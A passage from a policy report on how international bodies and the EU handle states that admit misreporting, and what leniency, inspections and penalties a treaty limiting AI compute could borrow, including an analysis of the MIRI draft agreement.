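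Senegal's disclosure made it harder and more expensive for the country to borrow. The IMF welcomed the country's openness but stopped payments under a lending programme worth about $1.8 billion, and credit rating agencies downgraded Senegal several times. An IMF mission left in November 2025 without agreeing on a new programme, and how to handle the debt was still unresolved at the end of that year.

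The IMF had good reasons to be cautious. It had made the earlier loans to Senegal, not to Sall, and it could not responsibly lend more until it knew how much the country owed. Much of the damage would have come eventually even if Senegal had admitted nothing, because it still had to repay the debts.

The case nevertheless gives other new governments a reason not to disclose their predecessors' misreporting. The government that revealed the false accounts had to cut spending and negotiate with creditors, after the people who falsified them had left office. If a new government in State A found a hidden data centre, it might expect similar treatment and quietly shut the site down instead of reporting it. The other parties could reduce that temptation by separating precautions from penalties. For example, they could insist on inspections until they understood the programme, but let the new government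 keep the benefits of the agreement.

### What each body could withhold

The size of a penalty mattered less than whether the state that had misreported needed what the body controlled.

| Body and state | What it could withhold | What the state stood to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal parties, Russia | Grants, some export markets | Money it needed to convert its industry |
| Montreal parties, North Korea | HCFC trade | Very little, since it reported almost none |
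| Tuna commission, Japan | Part of a catch quota | About half its legal catch |
| Whaling commission, Russia | Nothing of value | Nothing, since commercial whaling had stopped |
| Paris committee, any party | No money or rights | Some reputation, through a published finding |
| IMF, Mozambique and Senegal | Loans | The loans, and the confidence of other lenders |

The IMF had the most leverage because other lenders and donors reacted to its decisions. This also made the effects of its response hard to control. It could decide when to resume its own payments to Senegal, but it could not stop investors from penalising the country for admitting that it had misreported.

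The tuna commission was in a more awkward position because Japan was the main market for southern bluefin tuna, and a trade ban would have hurt the other members' exporters as well. A cut in Japan's quota avoided that problem, but it worked only because Japan chose to accept it and remain a member.

An AI compute agreement would give its parties access to one another's reports, and possibly to chips or shared safety research. Threatening to withhold chips could work against a country that imports them freely under the agreement. It would work less well against China, because the United States already restricts sales of advanced AI chips there. China would lose little, as North Korea did when its HCFC trade was suspended, because it already largely does without those imports. To gain this leverage over China, the United States would first have to relax its restrictions, then be prepared to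 restore them if China failed to report.

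## How does the European Union deal with a member state that admits it has not reported?

Unlike the environmental, fisheries and financial bodies, the European Union has a court that can fine a member state whether or not the state agrees to the case. EU governments must report many things, including the laws they pass to carry out EU directives, the income of one another's taxpayers, and their own debts and deficits. They often fail to do so and often admit it. If a state admits the failure and quickly corrects it, the matter usually ends before it reaches court, but an admission alone does not stop a case.

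### From informal talks to a fine

The European Commission brings nearly all cases against member states. It often begins by asking the government what happened, in informal talks called a pre-infringement dialogue. If the talks fail, or the Commission sees no point in them, it can open the infringement procedure under Article 258 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It sends a letter of formal notice describing the suspected breach, and the government usually has two months to reply. If the Commission finds the reply unsatisfactory, it sends a reasoned opinion, which sets out the legal case and a deadline for compliance. If the state misses that deadline, the Commission may refer it to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

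The first judgment normally carries no fine. The Court declares that the state has broken EU law, and Article 260 obliges the state to put this right. If it does not, the Commission can return to the Court and ask for a lump sum, a daily penalty or both. A government that loses the first case can therefore do nothing for years without paying, until it loses a second.

A directive sets a goal that each state must reach through its own laws, and the state must tell the Commission which laws it has passed. If it does not, Article 260(3), which the Lisbon Treaty introduced in 2009, lets the Commission request a fine in the first case instead of having to bring a second. The Court may not exceed the amount requested. This breach is easy to prove because the Commission knows whether it received the notification. An admitted failure to declare a data centre would be about as easy to prove, so a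 compute agreement could also provide for a penalty at the first finding of a breach.

### Most cases end early, but not quickly

From August 2025 to July 2026, the period covered by its latest annual report, the Commission started 332 informal dialogues and reported that 74 per cent were resolved, according to The Brussels Times' *Crackdown on EU law breaches intensifies as nearly 2,000 cases pursued* (2026). It also opened 874 infringement procedures, the most in ten years, and closed 499 after governments complied. It referred 61 cases to the Court and requested financial sanctions in 25, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €22b red tape cuts as single market focus deepens* (2026).

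According to the European Commission's *Simplification, Implementation and Enforcement* (2025), 95 per cent of the 345 cases closed in the first seven months of 2025 ended before the Commission had to go to court. The average case took 34.3 months, slightly less than in 2024.

The 95 per cent figure leaves out cases that are still open, so it overstates how effective the procedure is. The EU's auditors concluded in *Enforcing EU law* (2024) that the Commission had improved its handling of cases but still took too long to close them. Some states had not corrected a breach even after paying penalties for several years, according to The Brussels Times' *Enforcing EU law through infringement procedures takes too long, say auditors*. The Commission also decides for itself whether to sue, and the European Parliament's *Monitoring the application of European Union law in 2023, 2024 and 2025* criticises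 it for holding back even when a breach is clear and persistent.

EU governments are nevertheless sued routinely. In 2025 the Commission made 71 court referrals involving 21 of the 27 member states (Eunews, 2026), so a government that admits a breach does not stand out. In an agreement between a few rivals, the first admission would attract far more attention.

This procedure would be much too slow to enforce compute reporting. In 34.3 months, State A's cluster could complete 11 training runs of 90 days each. The Commission now plans to send a reasoned opinion within six months of the formal notice if a state still fails to notify it of its laws, according to the European Commission's *Questions and Answers on the Communication*. Even on that schedule, the cluster could complete two runs before the case reached a judge.

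### Denmark confesses and loses anyway

The leading case on admissions is the Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v Kingdom of Denmark* (1993). A company owned by the Danish state had invited bids to build a bridge across the Great Belt, a contract worth about 3 billion kroner. The conditions required the builder to use Danish materials, labour and equipment as far as possible, which EU law did not allow.

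Denmark deleted the clause shortly before the contract was signed in June 1989. That September, it acknowledged that the clause had been illegal and accepted liability towards the companies that had bid. It then argued that the Court had nothing left to decide on that point.

The Court rejected both arguments. Deleting the clause could not repair a competition already held under it, since the clause had probably influenced which companies joined each consortium and what they offered. The admission did not end the case either, because the Court had to determine whether there was a breach even if the state no longer denied it. Otherwise, a government could end any case by admitting the breach, and no judgment would establish the breach or the basis of the government's liability.

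A formal finding would also be useful after State A's admission because it would establish what State A had failed to declare and for how long, so a later government could not describe the omission as a misunderstanding. The Court's approach is stricter than the IAEA Board's in the South Korean case.

The Danish judgment also bars the Commission from widening a case beyond the complaints in its letter and reasoned opinion, because the state must have had a chance to answer every complaint. When the Commission later pointed to further changes in the bridge contract, the Court considered only those connected with the original complaints. A compute secretariat working under this rule would have to word its first notice carefully. If the notice mentioned only State A's first data centre, a case about a second data centre would require a new notice and new deadlines.

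State A could not defend itself by arguing that its undeclared run had done no harm. In a later case against Denmark, about revenue owed to the EU budget, the Court of Justice (2007) held that failing to comply is a breach in itself, whatever its effects.

### What six states paid for missing a deadline

The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law. Member states had to pass the necessary laws by 17 December 2021 and notify the Commission. In January 2022, the Commission sent letters of formal notice to 24 of the 27 states. In February 2023, it decided to refer eight of them to the Court, but it sued only six, because Spain and Italy passed their laws in time.

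The Court ruled against Poland in April 2024 and against the other five on 6 March 2025. The sums for those five come from the Court of Justice's *Failure to fulfil obligations* (2025).

| State | Lump sum | Daily penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | €34 million | None |
| Poland | €7 million | €40,000 |
| Czech Republic | €2.3 million | None |
| Hungary | €1.75 million | None |
| Estonia | €500,000 | €1,500 if still in breach at judgment |
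| Luxembourg | €375,000 | None |

Germany did not deny that it was late. It cited its 2021 elections and a dispute that had gone to a parliamentary conciliation committee, according to eucrim's *ECJ Ordered Several Member States to Financial Penalties*. The Court replied that domestic circumstances do not excuse a state's missed deadline, much as domestic law is no excuse under general international law.

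The size of these fines depends largely on the size of the country and the length of the delay. The Commission's 2023 guidelines use two formulas:

lump sum = €1,000 × seriousness × country factor × days of breach

daily penalty = €3,000 × seriousness × duration factor × country factor

The seriousness score runs from 1 to 20, and the country factor reflected the size of the state's economy and population. The Commission gave Germany a seriousness score of 10 and a country factor of 6.16, giving €61,600 a day. Germany was 561 days late, so the formula gives a total of about €34.6 million, close to what the Court ordered. The Commission had also requested a daily penalty of €240,240 if Germany still had no law at the time of the judgment. That amount included a duration factor of 1.3, on a scale from 1 to 3.

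Luxembourg's country factor was only 0.09, which made its daily rate €900. It passed its law on 17 May 2023, according to Delano's *Luxembourg condemned for late transposition of whistleblowers directive*, about 17 months after the deadline. The formula gives roughly €464,000, but the Court ordered Luxembourg to pay €375,000. The Court treats the Commission's proposal as a starting point. In the Polish case, it objected that the Commission gave every failure to notify the same seriousness score and used population in measuring a state's ability to pay.

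Neither Article 260 nor the formula includes a fixed discount for a confession. The Court can consider whether a government cooperated, but a government saves money more reliably by shortening the delay. Germany and Luxembourg passed their laws after the Commission sued them, which stopped the daily count but did not cancel the lump sum. By October 2025, every member state had the required laws, and the European Commission partly credits the Court's sanctions. But most of the 24 states had acted before any judgment, so many were probably just slow.

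Fines on this scale would do little to deter a secret training run. At Germany's rate of €61,600 a day, State A would owe about €22.5 million for hiding its cluster for a year, while the cluster's 10,000 chips alone cost $300 million. A government that badly wanted the model could accept the fine as a small added cost.

### Collecting from a state that refuses to pay

The Court can act much faster if waiting would cause serious harm. In February 2021, the Czech Republic sued Poland over the Turów coal mine, near their border. Within three months, the Court ordered Poland to stop mining while the case continued. Poland kept mining, so in September the Court imposed a penalty of €500,000 a day.

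Poland refused to pay this too, so the Commission deducted about €68 million from EU funds that Poland was due to receive. The mine never stopped operating, and the two governments settled the dispute in February 2022, with Poland paying compensation. The EU's General Court upheld the deductions in 2024.

The Court therefore took Poland's money without changing Poland's conduct. It could do so only because Poland receives large sums from the EU budget, from which the money could be deducted. A compute secretariat could not switch off State A's chips by issuing a judgment, and it would have no payments to deduct from unless the parties had set them up.

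### How tax authorities report to one another

Most reporting between EU governments never involves a court. Under Directive 2011/16/EU, their tax authorities exchange information about people and companies with income or assets in more than one country. Each state names a competent authority to handle these exchanges, which take three forms.

Automatic exchange happens on a fixed schedule, without a request. It first covered categories such as salaries, pensions and property income, and EU governments have since added bank accounts, tax rulings, sales through online platforms and other data. For information outside these categories, an authority can send a request explaining why it is likely to matter. The other authority must normally reply within three months, or within two if it already holds the information. It must investigate as it would for its own taxes, and it cannot refuse only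 because a bank holds the data.

The third method, spontaneous exchange, is the closest to volunteering a problem. An authority that has reason to think another country is losing tax must tell that country what it knows within a month of the information becoming available. A compute agreement could include a similar duty. If State B discovered that one of its chip dealers had supplied an unregistered data centre in State A, it would have to tell the secretariat without being asked.

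The European Court of Auditors examined the system in 2021 and visited five member states. It found that the legal framework was sound but the data was weak. Authorities did few checks on the quality of the data they sent, and records often lacked the tax number that the receiving country needed to match them to a person. The receiving authorities made too little use of what they received. The auditors also criticised the Commission for doing too little to check how well the exchange worked.

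The directive contributed to these gaps by requiring states to send, for the original categories, only the information that was "available" in their tax files. A state that had never collected the data could therefore send nothing without breaking the rule. The MIRI draft's reporting duty is stricter and does not allow this.

If a tax authority does not send the data it must send, the directive imposes no automatic fine on the state. The authority that should have received the data can complain, and the Commission can open an infringement procedure. The receiving state may not stop sending its own data in return. In a 1979 case about French restrictions on British lamb, the Court held that a member state may not take its own measures against another's breach. The directive allows one limited form of reciprocity, in which an authority may decline a request if the requesting state's laws prevent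 that state from providing similar information.

The European rule requires member states to keep sharing data during a dispute, whereas under New START each side withheld data in response to the other. Governments can accept the European rule because the Commission and the Court offer them another remedy, though a slow one.

### Greece corrects its deficit figures twice

EU governments also report their deficits and debts to Eurostat, the Commission's statistical office. These figures show whether a country is keeping to common budget rules, so a government struggling to meet the rules has a reason to make its figures look better.

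After a change of government in March 2004, Greece revised several years of its accounts. By September, its reported deficit for 2003 had risen from 1.7 per cent of national income to 4.6 per cent. The Commission then proposed giving Eurostat powers to audit national accounts, but member states agreed only to a weaker version in 2005 because they did not want Eurostat examining their own accounts.

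Another new Greek government took office in October 2009 and announced that the deficit for that year would be about 12.5 per cent of national income, compared with the 3.7 per cent forecast that spring. Eurostat had raised its figure to 15.4 per cent by November 2010, so even the government that exposed the problem had underestimated it. Lenders lost confidence, and in May 2010 Greece needed a €110 billion rescue from other euro countries and the IMF.

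No one fined Greece for the false figures, because EU law had no specific penalty for them. In 2010, member states accepted a new regulation that gave Eurostat wider access to the accounts of central, regional and local government during its visits. They had resisted such access five years earlier. In 2011, they added a fine of up to 0.2 per cent of national income for euro countries that misrepresent their deficit or debt intentionally or through serious negligence.

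Andreas Georgiou corrected the Greek figures after taking over the statistical office in August 2010. Greece prosecuted him for years over claims that he had inflated the deficit, although Eurostat repeatedly endorsed his figures. In 2017, a Greek court gave him a suspended sentence for sending the figures to Eurostat without his board's approval. Engineers and officials who helped State A correct its declaration might face similar treatment, and an agreement would need to protect them after the inspectors left.

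### Spain and Austria pay for their regions

Spain received the first fine under the new rules. In May 2012, it told Eurostat that its 2011 deficit was higher than it had reported weeks earlier, partly because the region of Valencia had left health spending out of its accounts for years. The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, fined Spain €18.93 million in July 2015, even though Spain had corrected the figure itself and the central government had not caused the error.

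The calculation starts at 5 per cent of the amount misreported. Valencia's correction was €1,893 million, which gave a starting figure of €94.65 million. The Council then cut this by 80 per cent for mitigating circumstances, including Spain's cooperation with the investigation. Spain challenged the fine, and the Court dismissed its case in December 2017.

Austria's fine concerned the state of Salzburg, where officials had failed to record debts from risky financial deals. The misreported amount was €1,192 million, so the starting figure for the fine was €59.6 million. In May 2018, the Council imposed a fine of €26.82 million, 55 per cent less than the starting figure. Austria's statistical office had known of a possible problem since December 2012 but did not inform Eurostat until October 2013.

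Spain disclosed its error faster and received the larger reduction. The Council weighed several factors in each case, so the ten-month delay may not explain the whole difference. But these rules explicitly take cooperation into account, unlike the formula for late notification, and a government can estimate in advance how much it would save. Both fines were far below the legal maximum, which for Spain would have been about €2 billion.

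The central governments paid for their regions' mistakes. This gives them a reason to supervise the regions more closely, but also a reason to hope that nobody looks for mistakes. A strict duty to report companies' training runs gives national governments the same two incentives.

### What could a treaty between rivals copy?

The staged procedure would transfer easily to a compute agreement, which could provide for informal questions, a formal notice, a reasoned finding and then a penalty, with deadlines of days instead of months. The agreement could also adopt the rule that a confession does not prevent a finding. A panel of experts could apply that rule if both sides had agreed in advance that neither could veto its report.

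Eurostat's access to government accounts would be harder, but not impossible, to copy, since rivals have accepted reciprocal inspections before. Even within the EU, the Commission has no general right to inspect a member state it suspects, so it relies heavily on complaints and on what governments tell it. The European Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026) proposes considering "robust fact-finding powers" for the Commission in certain new laws.

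Binding fines depend more on the Court. A member state accepts the Court's jurisdiction when it joins the EU and can escape it only by leaving and losing its access to the single market. The United States and China have no comparable common interest at stake in an AI agreement. The World Trade Organization gave its members something close to a compulsory court in 1995, but the United States blocked the appointment of new appeal judges, so the Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019.

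Rivals could replace some of the Court's power to impose financial penalties by paying deposits to a neutral third country when they joined. An independent panel could then release part of a violator's deposit to the other parties. The deposit would have to be enormous to matter to two governments as rich as the United States and China, and they might not trust the panel with it.

The Commission's role would also be hard to reproduce. It can start a case without a complaint from another government, and governments usually leave enforcement to it. Since the 1950s, only a handful of cases brought by one member state against another under Article 259 have reached judgment. In an agreement between two rivals, any complaint would come from the other side or from a secretariat that both sides paid for and could weaken. The ban on retaliation would then be much less attractive, because a government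 that gave up countermeasures would have few other ways to enforce the agreement.

Article 346 of the EU's own treaty also lets a member state withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. The Court reads this exception narrowly and can review its misuse. Rivals would want the same exception in an AI agreement, but without such a court, State A could invoke it for every military data centre, admit that it had not reported them, and claim that it had never been obliged to.

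## Does lighter treatment of those who confess produce more disclosure?

The Council of the EU cut Spain's fine by 80 per cent, partly because Spain cooperated after correcting its own deficit figures. A discount like this may encourage other governments to come forward. Economists have modelled when leniency should encourage disclosure, and researchers have studied its effects on price-fixing cartels, factories and volunteers in a laboratory. On the whole, lighter treatment brings more confessions, but mainly from violators who fear exposure. It is much less certain to work between states, which have no common authority to promise leniency or carry out a punishment.

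### When confessing is the cheaper choice

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, compare the cost of confessing with the cost of staying silent. A silent violator faces a probability p that the authorities will catch it, and a penalty F if they do, so silence costs p × F on average. If the penalty for confessing is r, the violator will confess when

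r ≤ p × F

Suppose the full penalty is 100 and the chance of detection is 0.2. The expected penalty for staying silent is then 20, so a violator will confess if the penalty for confessing is 20 or less. If it is 30, the violator will stay silent. A violator that dislikes risk might accept a penalty slightly above 20 to be certain of the outcome.

| Chance of detection | Most a violator will pay to confess | Discount needed |
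|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 5% | 5 | 95% |
| 20% | 20 | 80% |
| 50% | 50 | 50% |
| 90% | 90 | 10% |

Leniency achieves little without detection, because a violator who can't be caught has no reason to confess, even in return for a full pardon. The chance of detection depends on both the number and the quality of inspections. If inspectors visit half of all sites but miss 60 per cent of the violations there, the chance is only 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 per cent. Under a compute agreement, a party would therefore have more reason to admit to a data centre with 100,000 chips, which satellites could probably find, than to a few hundred chips in an ordinary building.

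A well-chosen discount does not encourage violations. If the penalty after confessing is 20, a party that would gain 15 from a violation will still comply, and one that would gain 30 will still violate, just as they would without the discount. But if the penalty after confessing is only 5, the party that would gain 15 will commit the violation and then confess. *Leniency programs and cartel prosecution* (Motta and Polo, 2003) recognises this danger but concludes that, under the best policy, the improvement in enforcement outweighs it.

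In the simplest version of the model, inspectors save money by not inspecting parties that confess. This would be unwise with State A, which might admit to one data centre to hide a larger one. Kaplow and Shavell also analyse violations of differing severity, and their formula gives the share of confessors that inspectors should still examine. Suppose the penalty is 5 for admitting to a small undeclared cluster, 20 for admitting to a large one, and 100 in total for being caught lying. Inspectors must then examine enough parties that a party with a large cluster can't expect a lower penalty by reporting nothing or admitting only to a small one. This requires examining 20 per cent of the parties that report nothing and (20 − 5) / (100 − 5), or about 16 per cent, of those that admit to a small cluster, so a minor confession should reduce scrutiny only slightly.

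The discount should also depend on how much evidence the authorities already have. Kaplow and Shavell recommend a large reduction when the police have little and a small one when they have a lot. They also explain why some violators stay silent despite a discount. The discount may be too small, or the violators may underestimate the chance of detection or know that their own violation is unusually hard to find. Others may not realise they have broken a rule. This last reason applies to a government that a company has deceived, because a discount cannot persuade it to report a training run it does not know about.

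### What changes for a state

For a state, the formal penalty may be the least serious consequence of confessing. A confession can damage its reputation and give up the advantage it gained by hiding. Other states may also retaliate, even if the agreement promises leniency. State A would have to weigh these consequences against what it would suffer if the others caught it. The figures below are invented and assume that State A has a full amnesty and is still training its model.

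| Cost to State A | If it confesses | If the others catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Formal penalty | 0 | 100 |
| Damage to reputation | 10 | 30 |
| Loss of the advantage | 40 | 40 |
| Retaliation | 15 (a 30% chance of losing 50) | 50 |
| Total | 65 | 220 |

With a 20 per cent chance of detection, State A loses 44 on average by staying silent, so it will not confess even though confessing carries no formal penalty. It would confess only if the chance of detection reached about 30 per cent. Under these assumptions, spending on finding hidden sites would increase disclosure more than any further leniency could.

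A prosecutor can usually keep a promise of immunity to a company, but a treaty secretariat cannot guarantee leniency to a state. It cannot stop one party from imposing trade restrictions on another, just as the IMF could not stop lenders from penalizing Senegal after it confessed. The threat of punishment is also unreliable, because punishing a state is burdensome and each government may prefer to leave it to the others. From the IAEA Board's treatment of South Korea and Iran, a government would find it hard to predict how it would be rewarded for confessing or punished for hiding a violation.

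### Evidence from cartels

Companies in a price-fixing cartel secretly agree to keep their prices high. In 1993, the US Justice Department revised its leniency programme so that the first member to report a cartel and cooperate fully could escape government penalties. Applications for leniency surged, but this does not prove that the policy reduced price-fixing, because nobody can count the hidden cartels.

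*Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) gets around this problem with a model of how cartels form and collapse. If leniency helps the authorities find cartels, discoveries should jump when it begins, then fall later if it also deters companies from forming them. Miller tested the model on all the charges the Justice Department brought against cartels over 20 years, and the results were consistent with both effects. But according to *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2008), a similar study by Brenner found no significant increase in deterrence after the EU introduced leniency in 1996.

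Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall estimated in 2015 that 80 to 90 per cent of leniency applications reached the US Justice Department after it had opened an investigation. This fits the model, because an investigation raises the chance of detection. It also suggests that leniency in a compute agreement would mostly produce fuller admissions from parties already under suspicion, rather than early warnings about unknown projects.

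American leniency also relies on the threat of prison, which no treaty body can use against a state. Werden, Hammond and Barnett (2011), in *Deterrence and Detection of Cartels*, call the prospect of prison the "single greatest incentive" for individuals to report themselves. All three worked at the Justice Department, so they were defending their own programme, but their reasoning is plausible. A company can compensate an executive for a fine but cannot serve the executive's prison sentence. A compute agreement could require each party to make hiding a training run a crime, which might frighten company executives but would do little to frighten officials who hid a run on their own government's orders.

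### Confession in the laboratory

Bigoni and her colleagues could count every cartel because they created the market as an experiment. They recruited 390 people in Stockholm and Rome in 2007 and paired them, with each person playing a company that set prices over many rounds. Two players formed a cartel if they agreed to discuss prices. When the rules included enforcement, a cartel had a 10 per cent chance of being discovered each round, and each member lost 200 points if it was. Successful price-fixing earned each player an extra 80 points a round.

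The experimenters varied what happened to a player who reported the cartel. Without leniency, both players paid the full fine. With leniency, a player who reported alone paid nothing while the partner paid in full. In another version, the lone reporter also received the partner's fine as a reward.

| Rules | How often players reported an existing cartel | Share of rounds with a cartel |
|---|---|---|
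| No enforcement | Not possible | 96.1% |
| Fines only | 9.2% | 58.3% |
| Fines and leniency | 50.7% | 26.4% |
| Fines and a reward | 93.7% | 23.0% |

Leniency made reporting over five times as common and more than halved the presence of cartels. However, average prices were no lower than without any enforcement, partly because the surviving cartels were more stable. An increase in confessions is therefore an incomplete measure of success.

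Many players reported in order to betray their partner or take revenge. Under leniency, 70 per cent of those who undercut the agreed price also secretly reported the cartel in the same round. Even without leniency, some players whose partner had cheated them reported the cartel, though they lost 200 points by reporting and would have lost only 20 on average by staying silent.

*Trust, Leniency and Deterrence* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2014) reports a later experiment in which leniency combined with a high fine deterred cartels even when the authorities had no chance of finding them independently, because players feared that their partners would report them. This is an important exception to the rule that leniency needs detection, but it depends on having a partner who might report the violation.

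A state that hides its own training run may have no partner government that could report it, but it may still depend on a foreign chip dealer, a cloud company or a second state that hosts some of the equipment. An agreement could offer immunity to the first of these to come forward, which would make the hidden run more likely to be detected. The laboratory results support this kind of leniency better than they support an amnesty for the state that hid the run. However, the participants were volunteers playing for about €25, so the results are a weak guide to how governments would behave when national security is at stake.

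### What companies do after they confess

According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, the US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy can reduce or waive penalties for companies that report their own violations and commit to policing themselves. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) examined whether such companies deserve the trust this implies. Their research covered hundreds of industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, according to the magazine.

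Regulators shifted their attention away from companies that had reported themselves. Companies that had also committed to self-policing later complied better and improved their environmental performance, so Toffel and Short concluded that the reduced attention was justified. In a 2008 version of the paper, they had found strong evidence of improvement at facilities with clean records but none at those with a history of problems. Short also found that regulators got better results by watching companies than by warning them.

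These findings concern what happens after a confession and do not establish that a larger discount would have produced more confessions. Companies chose whether to come forward, and those that did may already have been more willing to improve. For a compute agreement, the research supports relaxing inspections after a first admission by a party with a good record. It does not support relaxing them for a party that repeatedly has to correct its declaration, as Assad's Syria did. The agency could also inspect American factories under national law, whereas a secretariat has only the access the parties grant it.

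### Should the parties manage violations or punish them?

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states usually break treaties without choosing to, whereas all the research above treats a violation as a choice. In their view, governments generally join treaties that suit them and intend to keep them. When they fail, it is mostly because the text is ambiguous, they lack the money or staff to carry it out, or change takes time. Chayes and Chayes therefore preferred to manage violations through open reporting, technical help and discussion, and thought sanctions too burdensome for governments to use regularly.

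George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that states mostly comply and rarely face punishment, but suspected this was because most treaties require little more than states would have done anyway. A "deep" agreement requires a state to act very differently from how it otherwise would, so cheating is more tempting and the punishment has to be heavier. If the chance of detection is 20 per cent, a penalty of 50 is enough to deter a party that would gain 10 by cheating, but the penalty has to be 300 if the party would gain 60.

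Several admitted failures fit the management view. Zambia counted some refrigerants twice, and Albania found an old, unwanted stockpile of chemical weapons. Neither country had much to gain from its failure, so forgiving it was unlikely to encourage others. Soviet whaling and Assad's chemical weapons fit the enforcement view, since both governments understood the rules and deceived the other parties for years. Russia's failure to stop making CFCs supports both views. Russia lacked the money to convert its industry, as Chayes and Chayes would expect, but donors also made their payments depend on its answers to the ozone committee.

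Admitted failures probably make the management view look stronger than it is, because they include a disproportionate share of honest mistakes. A government that made an honest mistake has little reason to hide it, while one that cheated will often stay silent unless someone exposes it or a new government takes over.

Management might be enough for a shallow AI agreement, which required reports only of runs that governments were content to disclose. If a deeper agreement required a government to give up a model that it thought decisive for its security, the argument of Downs and his colleagues would be hard to reject. Even then, the parties could help those that lacked the capacity to comply and reserve penalties for deliberate concealment. State A would naturally claim incapacity, so the secretariat would first have to establish who knew about the run.

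### Confessing once the benefit is secure

The most serious objection to leniency is that State A could finish training its model in secret and then confess. In the earlier example, State A would lose 65 by confessing during training, including 40 for the advantage it would give up. Once the model is finished and nobody can take it away, State A keeps that advantage whether or not it confesses. It would then lose only 25 by confessing, compared with 20 per cent of 180, or 36, by staying silent.

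State A will therefore confess after training but not during it, when the other parties could still have used the warning. It can also plan this from the beginning, because it gains 40 from the run and loses 25. A heavier penalty for confession would not solve the problem. State A would stay silent if the formal penalty exceeded 11, and at 11 its total loss would be 36, which is still less than its gain. Under these assumptions, only better detection or heavier penalties for hiding could deter the plan.

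Supporters of leniency usually reply that it should come with conditions, such as early disclosure. The parties could waive the whole penalty if State A reported a 90-day run within the first ten days, and waive much less of it if State A reported after training finished. Kaplow and Shavell note that an early report of a toxic spill can help limit the damage, and a report on day 10 would similarly leave time to respond. But the discount should never fall to zero, or a party that had missed the deadline would have no reason to confess. For a new government, the ten-day period should start when it learns of the run, since it could not have reported the run earlier.

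Another condition is full disclosure. State A would lose its discount if inspectors later found a second, undeclared site, which gives it a strong reason to search its own records before it confesses. But if the rule also covered honest omissions, a new government might delay confessing until it was certain it had found everything, which could take years. It would be safer to cancel the discount only if the government knew about the omitted site or could have found it with a reasonable search.

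The parties could also require State A to surrender what it gained. This would remove the profit from strategic confession, but it would raise State A's loss from confessing back to 65, well above its loss of 36 from staying silent. State A would then hide the finished model. To reverse that choice at the same level of detection, the parties would have to raise the formal penalty for hiding from 100 to about 245. Since State A could not prove that it had deleted the model, it might instead delay its next large run or submit the model for testing, though either would make up for only part of the advantage.

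Finally, the parties could limit how often a state can receive lighter treatment, so that State A could not routinely break the rules, confess and accept the reduced penalty. Cartels show that this risk is real. Of the 510 firms that the European Commission fined for collusion between 1998 and 2014, 89 were "multiple offenders", according to FREE Policy Briefs, although some of them may have run several cartels at once rather than reoffended after a fine. In the first experiment by Bigoni and her colleagues, players immediately re-formed close to 40 per cent of convicted cartels when there was no leniency. They seldom did so under leniency, probably because a secret report had destroyed their trust in each other. Loss of trust would not stop a state acting alone from reoffending, because it needs no partners.

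Banning second penalty discounts would give a repeat offender little reason to confess. Reducing the discount each time would preserve some incentive while penalising repeated violations more heavily. The parties would also have to decide whether one government's confession should reduce the discount available to its successor, since a smaller discount might deter the successor from disclosing a second hidden programme.

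## What would the proposed AI agreements do with a party that confesses?

The MIRI draft does not treat a party more leniently for confessing. It requires a government that discovers a run within its own territory to report and halt it, and the run may resume only if the agreement's technical body approves. Apart from that duty, Scher and colleagues do not distinguish between a breach that a party admits and one that others detect. Other designs rely on penalties agreed in advance, access to chips and markets, or the threat of sabotage, and none of them clearly provides for a confession.

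### The MIRI procedure, article by article

Under Article II, AI development that breaks the training limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". This assumption would apply to State A, whose admitted run was 31 times the limit. The draft does not specify whether State A could rebut it by showing that it had been building something harmless.

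Article X covers the gathering of information. Parties use their own satellites and intelligence services, promise not to hide things from those of other parties, and protect whistleblowers. Any party with credible information may request a challenge inspection, which needs the approval of the agreement's Executive Council. The host must then open the site within 24 hours, and until it does, officials may watch the building and search people and vehicles leaving it. The host and the requesting party must both accept the inspectors, and no party has to admit more than 20 inspections a year. That limit is high by historical standards. In 1963, according to War on the Rocks, the United States wanted seven inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban and the Soviet Union offered three. The two sides never agreed on such a ban.

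Article XI deals with disputes. A party that raises a concern is entitled to an acknowledgement within 36 hours and an explanation within five days. If that does not settle the matter, the Executive Council decides whether there was a violation. It may then require extra monitoring or restrictions, order the violator to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. The article sets no deadline for the Council's decision and no scale for matching penalties to violations.

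Article XII allows a party to take Protective Actions if it has credible evidence that another state is trying to develop superintelligence, or is about to. These actions include cyberattacks on a training project, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. The party must treat them as a last resort and publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, although a training run is not an armed attack, which is what that article refers to.

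A confession gives the other parties the credible evidence they need to act on this threat. However, they must stop once the coalition certifies that the activity has ended, or once State A verifiably surrenders or destroys the chips. State A could remove most of the grounds for an attack by halting its run and giving up its cluster. The draft therefore offers some protection to a party that confesses early, although it doesn't present this as a reward.

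State A could not escape by leaving the agreement. Article XV requires 12 months' notice, during which a departing party must hand over or disable all its large clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. It remains exposed to Protective Actions afterwards. Withdrawal is also almost useless as a response for the other parties, because a government that left in protest at State A's hidden chips would have to hand over or disable its own large clusters and equipment.

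### What if the party that confesses has a veto?

The Executive Council initially has two members, the United States and China, and acts only by consensus. It approves challenge inspections, appoints the head of the technical body and controls the budget. Each member can also veto the technical body's decisions. The draft does not require a member to step aside when the Council considers that member's conduct.

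If State A were neither the United States nor China, the procedure could work as long as those two agreed, though either could shield an ally. If State A were one of the two, it could block a finding against itself, an order to surrender hardware and any inspection of a suspected second site. It might choose not to block them if, for example, a new government wanted to expose its predecessor. But if it were hiding another cluster, it would use its veto to keep inspectors away.

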